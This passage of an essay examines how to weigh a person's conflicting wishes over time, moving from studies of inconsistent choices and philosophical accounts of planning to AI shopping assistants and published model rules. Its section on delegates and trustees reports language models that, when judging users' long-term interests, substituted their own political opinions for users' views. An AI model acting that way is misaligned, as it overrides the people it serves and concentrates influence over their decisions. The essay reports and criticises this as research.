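Neural networks trained on one person's answers had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. A version of the older language model GPT-2, trained on everyone's answers together, had a gap of only 5 points but made more errors for every group. A better model could narrow these gaps but not eliminate them. If someone gives their less common answer to a question 20% of the time for no discernible reason, even a perfect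 model will be wrong about that question 20% of the time.

If people change how they decide, predictions based on their earlier answers should get worse over time, whereas random variation should keep them equally bad. The study tested this by training a network on one session and using it to predict answers in later ones. For people who were unstable on both measures, errors increased with the number of questions since training for three of the four training sessions, and the increase for the other was not quite significant. So at least some of these people probably changed how they decided, though tiredness could have a similar effect.

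Many of the more stable participants relied on fewer characteristics in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them or got tired, and their choices would look the same in either case.

The participants were not doctors, and their answers affected no real patients. More careful decision-makers might be more consistent, but they might also change their principles more as they learned from actual cases.

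### How many selves fit the data

A researcher who knows only a person's choices can almost always explain them by supposing enough selves. If someone chooses the city over the coast, we can explain this as a majority vote among hidden selves by adding one who ranks city, coast, farm and another who ranks farm, city, coast. Both prefer the city to the coast, and their votes on the other two pairs cancel out. Adding two selves for each pair explains any pattern of choices among the three places with at most six selves.

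Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, prove a much more general result. Even if we know exactly how a person combines their selves' preferences, the theory typically makes no testable predictions unless we limit the number of selves. An earlier version of the paper, from 2012, shows that under an added assumption, five selves are generally enough to explain each "mistake" in a person's choices, so 50 would be enough for ten mistakes.

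The result limits what all these experiments can show about the voting analogy. The answers of May's 17 students fit a vote among three criteria that he had specified in advance, so his theory could have failed. If he had been free to add criteria afterwards, he could have explained any answers. Jackson and Yariv avoided this problem by telling planners whose interests to combine, but they could do this only because the interests belonged to other people.

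The natural way to study successive selves is to ask each one for its ranking when it exists. We can then fix the number of selves before looking at any decision, and compare what the person does with what each voting rule recommends. But the number of selves would still depend on how often we ask.

### From weeks to decades

Most of the evidence here concerns several criteria considered at once, or choices repeated over minutes, days or weeks. It is little help in predicting whether Fernando will want to leave his money to his children when he retires. We also can't extrapolate from the kidney study, because a change that is barely visible over two weeks might stop after a month or continue for forty years.

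To find out whether lives contain cycles, researchers would have to ask the same people to rank the same three or more options at three or more ages. Each self would have to rank whole histories, not just say where it wants to live now. Asking only sixty-year-olds about their past wishes would be quicker but less reliable.

Researchers would also have to ask each question several times at each age. Suppose a person's preferences never change, but they give an untypical answer one time in ten. If we ask them to compare city, coast and farm in pairs, once at 20 and once at 40, there is an 18% chance that their two answers about a given pair will differ. The chance that at least one of the three pairs appears to change is 1 − 0.82³, so about 45% of people whose preferences never changed would seem to have changed their minds.

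## Philosophical argument: planning in place of voting

Several philosophers think that giving each self a vote misdescribes the problem by treating a life as something like a committee. They see one agent with a whole life to lead, who needs to know how to make plans and when to give them up.

### One body and one life

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard (1989) replies to Parfit by granting, for the sake of argument, that no deep fact makes someone identical to the person who will have their body in the future. She then asks what makes them one person even now. When surgeons cut the nerves joining the two halves of the brain, the halves can work separately. One man with a divided brain tried to hug his wife with one arm and shove her away with the other. If the halves always sent conflicting orders to the limbs, neither would get anything done, so they have to reach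 one decision because they share a body.

People also choose among their desires for reasons, rather than waiting to see which is strongest, and so treat some way of choosing as their own. Korsgaard thinks that choosing this way involves their future, because careers, friendships and families take years. She argues that someone is one person because they lead one life, not the other way around, as people usually think.

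Korsgaard thinks it is misleading to read this as advice to successive selves to cooperate, because that reading assumes that the present self already has reasons of its own, independent of later selves. A twenty-year-old who wants to raise a family wants something that only an older self can finish. If Korsgaard is right, a self's ranking partly reflects plans it shares with other selves, so we can't simply collect the rankings and then decide how to combine them.

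Parfit compared a person to a nation, but Korsgaard prefers the comparison with a state, which exists only once its citizens have a way of settling conflicts and making decisions. Many states do this by voting, though. To act as one, a person needs some procedure that ends in a single decision, and a majority vote, an average or a dictator would all provide one. Her point about shared reasons is a better objection to voting, but it has less force when selves share few plans, as in the city, coast and farm example. In *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, Anomaly (2008) argues that Kantian replies like hers fail to break the link Parfit drew between what persons are and how they should choose.

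Korsgaard also cares how a change comes about. A coward who chooses to take a drug that makes them brave may become very different and still be the author of their life, unlike someone whose character a surgeon alters without asking. Blandine's case is harder to place, since she neither chose to stop wanting to be a musician nor had the change forced on her.

### How plans guide a life

Michael Bratman has developed the most detailed theory of planning. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), he starts from the fact that people have limited time and attention, so they settle some questions in advance and leave the details for later. Someone who decides to earn a law degree doesn't yet know how to pay for it or what to specialise in. But they now know which problems to work on next, and they can rule out options that don't fit, such as a job abroad starting in the same month. They can later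 switch from criminal law to tort law without giving up the larger plan.

Planning can replace voting only if a person's successive selves don't keep reopening the question. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) argues that people usually do better by not reconsidering their intentions, and that when they do reconsider, the burden of proof is on the alternative. But a clear present preference for something else normally meets that burden, and Bratman calls ignoring such a preference "policy worship".

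People can also adopt policies about how to reason. Bratman holds that valuing something, in the basic case, means having a policy of treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. A person may agree that sport, politics and music are all good, but let only music affect their choices. These policies determine which considerations count and how much. They can represent the person's own standpoint because they connect decisions made at different times, which a passing desire does not.

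Suppose you have a policy of drinking one glass of wine at dinner, because a second would spoil your evening's work. When someone offers you a second glass, you want it, just this once. Bratman thinks the policy represents you better than the desire does, because the policy organises many evenings while the desire concerns only one.

The desire may still be what you care about most at that moment, so keeping to the policy can look like a failure to govern yourself. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, answers that a planner can also aim to govern their own life over time. If you care about that enough, you have a present reason to keep to the policy, and your overall view may shift back to favoring one glass.

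This aim also matters when a person's values never change. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Suppose he thinks the two options can't be compared. If he chooses his mother one day and the Free French the next, each decision fits something he values, but he isn't carrying out a plan. Keeping to his first decision gives him continuity without going against his values. A vote among his daily selves would not help, because none of them can rank the two options.

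### The no-regret condition

Planners need a way to tell resolutions worth keeping from ones that have lost their point. Bratman proposed one in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*. According to Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, it requires a person who forms an intention to expect two things:

- If they follow through, they won't regret it.
- If they don't follow through, they will regret it.

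The toxin in Bratman's title comes from a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make you ill for a day or two. If you have the intention at midnight, you get the money in the morning, whether or not you later drink. Most philosophers think a rational person can't form this intention, because such a person can see that by noon there will be no reason to drink.

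We can apply the condition to the puzzle, to dinner and to cases from earlier sections:

| Plan | Regret keeping it? | Regret dropping it? |
|---|---|---|
| One glass at dinner | no | yes |
| Drinking the toxin | yes | no |
| Blandine's old plan to play in a band | yes | no |
| Staying in one's country, if content either way | no | no |
| Staying in one's country, if sorry either way | yes | yes |

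The condition supports the plan for dinner and rejects the toxin. It also lets Blandine give up music, assuming her wish to play never returns. The last two plans each meet only half of the condition, because the decision changes the self who will look back. In those cases, the person can't use expected regret to decide whether to stay.

Hinchman argues that meeting both halves isn't enough. Suppose you have an important lecture to prepare, and reconsidering in the morning whether to drink the toxin would be worse for you than being ill. You wouldn't regret drinking it, because you would have kept your mind on the lecture, and you would regret the distraction if you reconsidered. But Hinchman thinks you couldn't intend to drink, because your lack of regret would have nothing to do with your reasons for drinking.

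He suggests instead that a person who forms an intention presumes their later self can reasonably trust them. This fits the wine example well, since you made the policy while thinking clearly about your evenings. It is harder to see why Blandine should trust her former self about which career to choose now, even if that self thought about it carefully.

### Resolute choice

Pettigrew's *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) describes someone who wants to spend five minutes on social media at one o'clock. Their second choice is to stay off it, and their last is to spend half an hour there. Once they log on, they will want the half-hour most and staying off least. By the time they log off, they will have returned to their original ranking.

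If they predict all this and allow for it, they will stay off and get only their second choice. They could instead install an app that logs them off after five minutes, if it doesn't cost too much. Under the philosopher Edward McClennen's theory of *resolute choice*, they don't need the app. They adopt the plan they most prefer at one o'clock, log on, and stop after five minutes because that was the plan.

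Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, presents resolute choice as a solution to circular preferences over time. Her dieter, Dennis, would at first rather keep to his diet voluntarily than have his jaws wired shut. Later he would rather have them wired than break the diet, and later still he would rather break the diet than keep to it. He goes in a circle if he decides one comparison at a time, but keeps to the diet if he carries out his first plan.

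Pettigrew objects that a person who can plan a whole life would have to follow the first such plan forever, even after their values change. McClennen's aim is less one-sided, since he wants to find a fair bargain between a person's selves at different times. But to say which bargains are fair, he would need some way of weighing the selves' interests, which is what voting and averaging were meant to provide.

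Bratman doubts that an earlier and a later self can strike a bargain, because the earlier self won't be there to respond if the later one breaks it. He prefers to compare a planner with the generations who build a cathedral. Each can continue what the last one began, though it can't affect the earlier builders.

### Bargaining without a vote

The psychiatrist George Ainslie accepts the idea of successive selves but offers no procedure for combining their preferences. *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining* (Ainslie and Monterosso, 2003) begins with evidence that people and animals discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, dividing a reward's value by 1 + kD, where D is the delay and k measures impatience.

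Suppose someone goes to a party every week. Heavy drinking is worth 55 to them at the time, a clear head the next day is worth 100, and k is 1 per day. At the party, the clear head is worth only 100/2 = 50, so they drink. But suppose they expect to do at later parties whatever they do tonight:

| Parties decided together | Value of drinking | Value of clear heads |
|---|---|---|
| One | 55 | 50 |
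| Two | 61.9 | 61.1 |
| Three | 65.5 | 67.4 |

With three parties at stake, they stay sober. Under exponential discounting, adding more parties would multiply both values by the same number, so the choice would never change.

Experiments support this effect. Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello had students choose between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones. The students chose the larger rewards more often when one decision covered five weeks than when they decided each week. Merely suggesting that today's choice might predict later ones also helped, though less. Ainslie and Monterosso found that rats tolerated longer delays when one choice determined the rewards for three trials.

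Outside the laboratory, nobody forces a person to decide about several parties at once. Ainslie and Monterosso suggest that people do so by treating each choice as a precedent. Someone who gives in tonight has less reason to expect restraint next week, so the selves face something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each cooperates to keep the others cooperating. Later selves can't punish earlier ones, but the prospect that they will stop cooperating serves as a threat.

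In one thought experiment, an angel tells someone trying to quit smoking that they will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever they do now. Refusing a cigarette today then seems pointless, as it does if the angel instead promises that they will never smoke after today. Refusing is worth the effort only while the smoker is unsure whether they will smoke later. The first case also suggests how a bad habit can sustain itself, since a smoker who is sure of failing tomorrow has little reason to try today.

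No self needs to know how the others rank the options, and none gives up its own preferences. But the bargain works only because every self wants the later rewards. The drinker at the party still wants a clear head tomorrow, but wants another drink more. Once Fernando stops caring about charity, the prospect of giving it more of his pension won't persuade him to give this month.

### Whether planners escape the theorems

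A person who always keeps their first plan lets their first self decide, while one who revises whenever they like lets each present self decide. Both methods avoid Arrow's impossibility only by having a dictator.

The no-regret condition appears to offer a middle way. Suppose the forty-year-old in the running example keeps to what the twenty-year-old wanted whenever the sixty-year-old would regret a change, and otherwise does what they prefer at forty. If the selves at 20 and 60 agree about two places, their shared preference decides. If they disagree, the forty-year-old breaks the tie. For three selves with strict rankings, this rule is the same as majority voting.

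It therefore produces the same cycle. The forty-year-old shouldn't leave the city for the coast, because the sixty-year-old would regret it. The forty-year-old may leave the city for the farm, because the sixty-year-old would be glad. The other two selves disagree about whether the farm or the coast is better, so the forty-year-old may choose the coast over the farm.

But a planner needs only one plan worth keeping, and Bratman doesn't offer the condition as a way to rank every pair of options. If the forty-year-old adopts the farm as a new plan, the condition supports staying there, since the sixty-year-old would regret a later move to the coast. The cycle stops because the person has already made a decision, which isn't part of any of the three rankings.

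Planning falls outside Arrow's framework because an aggregation rule must give the same result for any two people whose selves have the same rankings, while planning can give them different results. Two young men in the position Sartre describes could have identical values throughout life, but if one first chose to stay with his mother and the other to join the Free French, Bratman would have each keep to his own choice. Keeping to earlier choices gives earlier selves an advantage, because they make the first plans and later selves start from whatever those plans have left in place.

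Bratman argues that a plan keeps its authority only while the person's present outlook supports it, so planning does not amount to rule by the past. He accepts that an old project can collapse when a new one replaces it. Korsgaard similarly thinks that a belief or desire is more truly a person's own if they have examined and endorsed it than if it has merely lasted.

But if present endorsement is what matters, Hedden can say that the past intention doesn't matter in itself. It may still matter because it led someone to buy a ticket they can't return, or because reconsidering would waste time. Bratman agrees that these things matter, but thinks willpower sometimes requires more. He adds the aim of governing one's life over time, but that is also an aim the person has now. The present self is still the dictator by Arrow's definition, though it cares about keeping earlier plans.

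The two sides disagree about someone who doesn't aim to govern their life over time. Bratman argues that reason puts some pressure on people who can govern their lives in this way to want to do so. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* defines an irreducible requirement over time as one that a person can break without breaking any requirement that applies at a single moment. If Sartre's young man changes his mind every day and doesn't care about continuity, only such a requirement would make him irrational.

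*Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that there should be at least one norm for reasoning over time, which is to fill in the details of partial plans. Someone who intends to become a lawyer but keeps putting off the application might make no clear mistake on any one day. The article also considers whether requirements that apply at single moments could explain such a case.

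### When a plan no longer fits

For ordinary temptation, voting and planning often recommend the same thing. In Pettigrew's social media example, the selves before and after outvote the one online, so five minutes wins. But if each minute of the half-hour had a vote, the tempted selves would have almost all the votes. Even if five minutes wins, the person online still needs a reason to obey the vote. Planning theory explains that reason better, and also better explains why Sartre's young man shouldn't keep changing direction.

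The planning answer is less helpful when a person's values change permanently. Pettigrew points out that if people are autonomous whenever they endorse their desires at the time, an addict may count as autonomous. If they must also have endorsed those desires beforehand, a new parent may not count, because before adopting a child they preferred their old life. To separate the two cases, a planner has to say which self's endorsement counts.

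The same problem affects commitments that a person can't undo. The app that enforces five minutes takes an option away from the person online. Pettigrew asks whether this reduces autonomy. It seems to if each self should be autonomous, but perhaps not if the whole person should be. Bratman makes a related distinction about Ulysses, who successfully manages his future behaviour by having himself tied to the mast but does not govern himself while the sirens sing.

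Fernando's pension scheme works like the rope. Without the scheme, he couldn't count on his intention to give to charity in retirement, because he expects that he would regret keeping that intention and wouldn't regret dropping it. Bratman's theory therefore explains why the scheme is different from a resolution, but it doesn't establish whether Fernando's present values justify using the scheme against his later ones.

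Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, addresses that question by limiting what an earlier self may do. A young athlete may train for a professional career but should also get an education that would allow a different one. A later self whose core values have changed may drop the old plan, and Viganò thinks that keeping to it would be inauthentic. The earlier self must protect whatever any later self would need, such as health, education and income. Giving up a tenth of a comfortable pension would probably meet this requirement, which would permit Fernando to opt in but wouldn't show that he should.

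Averaging gives Fernando an answer once he has chosen the weights. In the earlier calculation, he should opt in if his present self has more than about 58% of the weight. Planning could help him apply the answer, since the policies Bratman describes can include how much weight to give different considerations. Fernando could adopt a policy of giving his present and retired selves equal weight, which favours leaving the money to his children. He could then keep to it when a moving appeal from a charity arrives the day before he has to sign. But he would still need a reason to choose equal weights, and his retired self might think equal weights gave his present self too much.

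## AI assistants: models and published rules for conflicting wishes

On a Sunday afternoon, a person tells the AI assistant that does their shopping to refuse any purchase after ten at night. At eleven on Tuesday night, the same person tells it to buy a coat. The assistant can refuse, hold the order until morning or buy the coat at once. Each choice favours one of the person's selves, even if the assistant's developers never thought about the question.

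Suppose three selves value the options like this, on one scale:

| | Refuse | Hold until morning | Buy now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday afternoon | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Tuesday night | 0 | 3 | 20 |
| Wednesday morning | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 16 | 20 | 24 |

Four of the rules from earlier sections then give three different answers:

| Rule | What the assistant does | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
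| The present self decides | buys | Tuesday's message |
| The first self decides | refuses | Sunday's message and what the person meant by it |
| Majority vote | holds the order | how all three selves rank the options |
| Average with equal weights | buys | how strongly all three selves feel, on one scale |

The "first" self here is the one who set up the block. That self's wishes need some interpretation, because someone who wants to stop buying clothes at night probably still wants to be able to pay for a taxi home.

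Holding the order wins the majority vote because the Sunday and Wednesday selves prefer it to buying, while the Tuesday and Wednesday selves prefer it to refusing. But the assistant can't ask the Wednesday self on Tuesday night, so it has to predict that self's ranking. If it counts only the selves who have sent a message, refusing and buying tie.

The average depends heavily on how much the coat is worth to the person on Tuesday night. If it were worth only 10 instead of 20, holding the order would win by 20 to 14. Only the Tuesday self can report that number, and it has a reason to exaggerate. Exaggerating wouldn't change the majority vote, which ignores strength of preference.

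### Giving an assistant a memory

Pitis's procrastinator, who keeps planning to start work tomorrow but always plays, has a similar conflict every day. In advance, a second day of play seems almost harmless, because playing for two days before working is worth 3.18 and playing for only one is worth 3.20.

Pitis is interested in AI agents that serve several objectives or several people. Here the objectives are play, with a discount factor of 0.5, and work, with one of 0.9. Pitis proves that if discount factors can differ, no way of combining objectives meets all of these conditions while ignoring what happened before the present moment:

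- Each objective ranks gambles by their expected value, and so does the combination.
- The objectives and the combination are all time-consistent.
- If every objective is indifferent between two prospects, the combination is too.
- The method works for any set of objectives and gives each one some influence.

The proof uses Harsanyi's theorem, which requires the combination to be a weighted sum with fixed weights. Suppose play and work each have a weight of 1. Seen from today, tomorrow's play counts for 0.5 and tomorrow's work for 0.9. When tomorrow comes, both count for 1 again. Today's sum and tomorrow's sum therefore rank some plans differently, unless both objectives have the same discount factor. Jackson and Yariv reached a similar conclusion about streams of consumption.

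Pitis solves this problem by letting the weights depend on the past, multiplying each one by its own discount factor after every period. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. A day of play is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a day of work 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the person works, as planned. Millner and Heal's changing weights for Constantine and Patience follow the same formula. Pitis adds that an agent only has to store one extra number for each objective, rather than its whole history.

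An assistant that forgets everything between conversations can't store even that, so it would start each day with weights of 1 and 1 and recommend play every time. In this model, the user can finish a plan only if the assistant remembers that they started it.

These weights make the first self a dictator, which Pitis wants to avoid. Historical discounting gives the weights carried over from the past only a share η of the influence. For the person who gradually comes to want play only once every ten periods, we have already seen the results for η = 0, 0.9 and 1. Some of the others are:

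| η | What the person does | Value to the first self |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | plays for 5 periods, then every tenth | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | plays for 3 periods, then every tenth | 2.932 |
| 0.95 | plays once, works for 23, then plays every tenth | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | plays once, works for 50, then plays every tenth | 3.198 |

At η = 0.3, the result is the same as when each present self decides alone, so a weak memory of past wishes may make no difference.

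The share also matters to someone whose wishes never change. If we scale the weights so that work always has a weight of 1, the original procrastinator still plays forever at η = 0.5. At 0.7 they play for two periods before starting work, and at 0.95 they play for one. However, Pitis's theorem doesn't determine how to scale the weights over time. Pitis calls this a normative question that future work should not settle just by finding a method that seems to work.

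A simpler proposal would let the present self commit for a fixed number of periods and then make a new commitment. Playing once and then working for 30 periods is worth about 3.09 to the first self whatever happens afterwards, compared with 3.00 for always working. Sunday's block on purchases could similarly last a month and then lapse unless the person renewed it. The weakness is that the procrastinator plays again at the start of every new commitment, and the shopper might buy a coat whenever the block lapsed.

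Pitis chose the numbers to illustrate the proofs and did not test historical discounting on real users. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) take the theory in a different direction in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, which cites Pitis. They ask how an AI system should treat several people over a long series of decisions. In their example, an assistant books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, it counts how often each friend has had their favourite kind of food so far. The assistant's score is the product of all these counts, as if each friend at each check were a separate individual.

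Suppose two friends share 20 dinners, ten of each friend's favourite kind. If one friend's favourites all come first, the counts are 10 and 0 at the first check, after ten dinners, and 10 and 10 at the second, so the product of all four counts is zero. If they alternate, the counts are 5 and 5, then 10 and 10, and the product is 2,500. Checking only at the end would give both schedules the same score.

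If we replace the friends with one person's Sunday and Tuesday wishes, this method favours taking turns. The assistant might allow two late purchases a month, for example. Klassen and colleagues offer the scheme as an illustration and say further work is needed to find which schemes suit people's preferences. Taking turns is less attractive when one purchase would use up all the savings.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

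OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from the developer of an application, then those from the user. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. So if Sunday's and Tuesday's messages are in the same conversation, the assistant should generally follow the present self and buy the coat.

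This is a sensible default for most conversations. Someone who asks for a blue logo and then a green one has changed their mind and wants a green logo. The default works less well for the block on purchases, because the person sent Sunday's message to control what happens after a later message.

When it isn't clear whether a user has changed the subject, OpenAI wants the model to lean towards treating the earlier context as relevant, taking into account how much time has passed. If the person had merely asked on Tuesday which coats were warmest, the block would presumably still apply. But OpenAI also says that ChatGPT may drop parts of a very long conversation, giving priority to the newest and most relevant messages, and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. An earlier self could therefore lose its influence without the user or the assistant deciding to overrule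 it.

The levels of authority could make Sunday's wish binding. A budgeting app could let people switch on a block, which the app would pass to the model as a developer's instruction that a user's message can't override. This would give the Sunday self the same kind of power that Fernando's pension scheme gives his present self, unless the person can switch the block off on Tuesday.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents them as a guide for situations that instructions don't explicitly address. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

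Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new edition adds a subsection on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. As Mowshowitz describes the guidance, the model should adjust to a user's history without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of the current request. So if Sunday's message was in a separate conversation, the assistant should treat it as evidence of what the person wants but still follow Tuesday's explicit order.

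In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may point this out and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". So on Tuesday night the assistant could remind the person why they set up the block, then buy the coat if they insist.

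OpenAI's approach resembles the version of Parfit's present-aim theory that considers what a person would want if they knew the facts and were thinking clearly. But OpenAI uses these informed wishes only for advice and lets the person's actual wishes decide. This rules out both majority voting and averaging as we applied them to the coat, since both use a prediction about Wednesday to help decide what happens on Tuesday.

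That reason does not explain why the Tuesday self should prevail over the Sunday self, however. Nobody has to predict the Sunday self's decision, because the person wrote it down. OpenAI also wants models to follow instructions because training them to decide which ones to obey, based on its own view of what is good for society, would mean ruling on moral questions very broadly. But an assistant that enforced the Sunday self's block would be following the user's view, not OpenAI's.

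Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. An example like the coat would be more useful, because it would show whether a user can give an instruction that their later instructions don't override.

Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, most recently in January 2026. According to Anthropic, it covers how Claude should balance helping Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude and the people who use it, and gives heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values. Ranking these parties wouldn't settle what to do about the coat, because the shopper is the same party on both days. Weighing helpfulness against other values might settle it, but only if the person's wellbeing can sometimes count against their request, and someone would still have to judge whether the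 coat is bad for them.

### Stated policy and actual behaviour

Published rules are evidence of what developers intend, but not of how their models behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

OpenAI has measured how often its models follow its published rules. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested several models on 596 short conversations, each designed to check one of 225 requirements in an earlier edition of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the models tested, graded each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a response counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

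Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the conversations aren't weighted by how important or common each situation is. The test also leaves out long conversations and the use of tools such as a shopping account, so a model could score very well without reconciling Sunday's instruction with Tuesday's. The scores also don't cover the Model Spec's newer guidance on memory, which OpenAI published seven months later.

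A useful test would give a model the block on Sunday, several unrelated tasks on Monday and the order for the coat on Tuesday. Researchers could vary how firmly the person worded the block, how much time had passed and whether the person mentioned a change of mind. This would show which rule the model follows in practice and whether it follows the same one every time.

### Delegates and trustees

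An assistant could also go beyond what any self has asked for and act on its own estimate of what is good for the user. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes this choice using political theory's distinction between a *delegate*, who votes as the people they represent would, and a *trustee*, who uses their own judgement about those people's interests.

Researchers had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, then asked four language models to vote on various policies for each one. A model acting as a delegate predicted how the person would vote, while a model acting as a trustee estimated how well off the person would be if they voted yes and if they voted no. Depending on the prompt, the models gave either a short-term and a long-term score or a score for each of the next six five-year periods. The researchers then combined the scores using different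 weights.

The same method applies to the coat. Suppose a model scores buying it at 70 in the short term and 40 in the long term, and not buying it at 50 and 55. Buying scores higher overall only if the short term gets more than about 43% of the weight.

Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own opinion of every policy, without mentioning any voter. On policies that divide experts, such as immigration and the minimum wage, votes cast as a trustee were closer to the model's own opinions:

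| | Agreement with the model's opinion, as delegate | As trustee, with most weight on the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

The change was greatest for imaginary Republicans. Their votes on these policies agreed with the model's opinion 19% of the time when it acted as a delegate and 62% when it acted as a trustee. For Democrats, agreement fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. Agreement rose from 54% to 76% for people earning less than $50,000 a year, but only from 73% to 78% for those earning more than $100,000.

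On five topics where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food, voting as a trustee usually brought the result closer to the experts' view. For example, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. The smallest OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, was an exception. Its agreement with the experts on tariffs fell from 64% when it voted as a delegate to 3% when it voted as a trustee. Fulay and colleagues found that its answers on tariffs depended on how they phrased the policy.

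The study's voters were imaginary, so no real person could confirm that the delegate had predicted their vote or that the trustee had served their interests. The models are also much older than today's best ones. But the two larger models showed bigger differences between the two roles than the smaller ones did, so greater ability may not solve the problem.

A trustee of this kind also differs from a rule that gives later selves a vote, because it estimates how well off someone will be in 20 years, not what they will want then. A person might end up poorer than they could have been but still prefer the life they led. The results suggest that when a model represents someone's long-term interests, it may attribute some of its own opinions to them. Fulay and colleagues point out that if many assistants worked this way, the companies that make them would gain a lot of power over people's decisions.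 They think users should at least know when an assistant is acting as a trustee.

### Advisers that reason with the user

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, looks for a middle course between obeying users and deciding for them. He imagines a personal adviser that builds one model of its user as they are and another of the person they aspire to be, and gives advice that brings the first closer to the second.

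When a user's aspirations change, an adviser could "drop anchor" and hold the user to the values they started with, or "chase the horizon" and accept every change. Lang rejects both as general policies, because the first would block real changes of mind and the second would encourage excuses.

Suppose our shopper set up the block because they wanted to become more careful with money, but says on Tuesday night that saving doesn't matter to them. Lang distinguishes three explanations:

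- The adviser misunderstood them, and they never aspired to be careful with money.
- They did aspire to it, but their values have really changed.
- They still aspire to it, but are denying this, or failing to see it, because they want the coat.

If the person is honest and knows themselves well, a few questions should show whether they were misunderstood or have changed. Someone who was misunderstood will say they "never" cared about saving, while someone who has changed will say they "no longer" do. Temptation is harder to recognise, because a person making excuses may use the same words.

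Lang draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of weakness of will. Sometimes two of a person's desires conflict only because of circumstances, as when they have one day in a town and want both to hike and to hear a concert. In other cases, the person has two incompatible ways of valuing the same thing. A would-be vegetarian may think that the taste of meat is no reason to eat it, yet still want to eat it for the taste. Weakness of will occurs only in the second kind of conflict, when the person acts on the view they don't endorse on reflection.

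Lang suggests that an adviser should normally support the view the user endorses on reflection, but remain open to challenge, because a desire the user does not endorse may be the start of a new aspiration. His example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes he is doing wrong. An adviser that always supported Huck's considered judgement would have told him to turn Jim in.

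Lang proposes *co-reasoning*, in which the user and the adviser each have to justify their claims. The adviser can point to patterns in the user's past behaviour, and the user can describe what they feel and have experienced. The more sudden, important and unexplained a change of values seems, the more justification the adviser may ask for. The adviser doesn't veto the user's choice, but it won't revise its picture of their aspirations without some support.

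On Tuesday night, this could mean that the assistant buys the coat but continues to assume that the person wants to save. The present self would then control the purchase, and earlier selves would have extra influence over future advice. That seems reasonable for a coat, which the person can probably return, but it gives earlier selves little protection when a single purchase does lasting damage.

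Asking for reasons also favours people who are good at giving them. Blandine lost her wish to play in a band without choosing to, and may be able to say only that it has gone. A tempted shopper who argues well could give a much better explanation, even though the shopper's aspirations haven't changed. People's moral answers can also vary from one session to the next for no obvious reason, so the adviser may demand an explanation for noise. An adviser that argues with someone every day may also shape the aspirations it is meant to discover.

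Lang acknowledges that an adviser can't be neutral about what counts as a real change of values. If users could choose their own theory of this too, they could also revise it. Before accepting a revision, the adviser would have to use the old theory to judge whether the change was real. If it judged the change real, it would have to give up the theory it had just relied on.

### What each rule gives up

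The theorems in earlier sections don't tell a developer which rule to choose, but they do show what each one costs:

| Rule for the assistant | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Follow the latest instruction | keeping to plans, and any vote for other selves |
| Follow the instruction that set up the block | any vote for later selves |
| Follow the majority | a guaranteed ranking when there are three or more options |
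| Average, with the same weights every day | keeping to plans, when the wishes it combines differ in patience |
| Average, with weights that depend on the past | treating people with the same present wishes alike |
| Historical discounting | some consistency, in exchange for some influence for later selves |
| Act only when all the selves agree | an answer whenever they disagree |

There is a majority winner among the selves in the coat decision, because the options lie on a line from refusing to buy it to buying it, and every self's ranking has a single peak along that line. If the same person were choosing among a coat, a concert and a donation, there might be no majority winner.

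Having the assistant ask the user again is often worthwhile, since the person may have forgotten about the block or typed the order by mistake. But it doesn't spare developers the choice between the selves, because the timing of the question determines which self decides. If the assistant asks at eleven on Tuesday night, the Tuesday self will answer and buy the coat at once. If it waits until breakfast, it will reach the Wednesday self, who would rather have had the order held. Waiting until breakfast also means holding the order, which the Tuesday self was trying to avoid.

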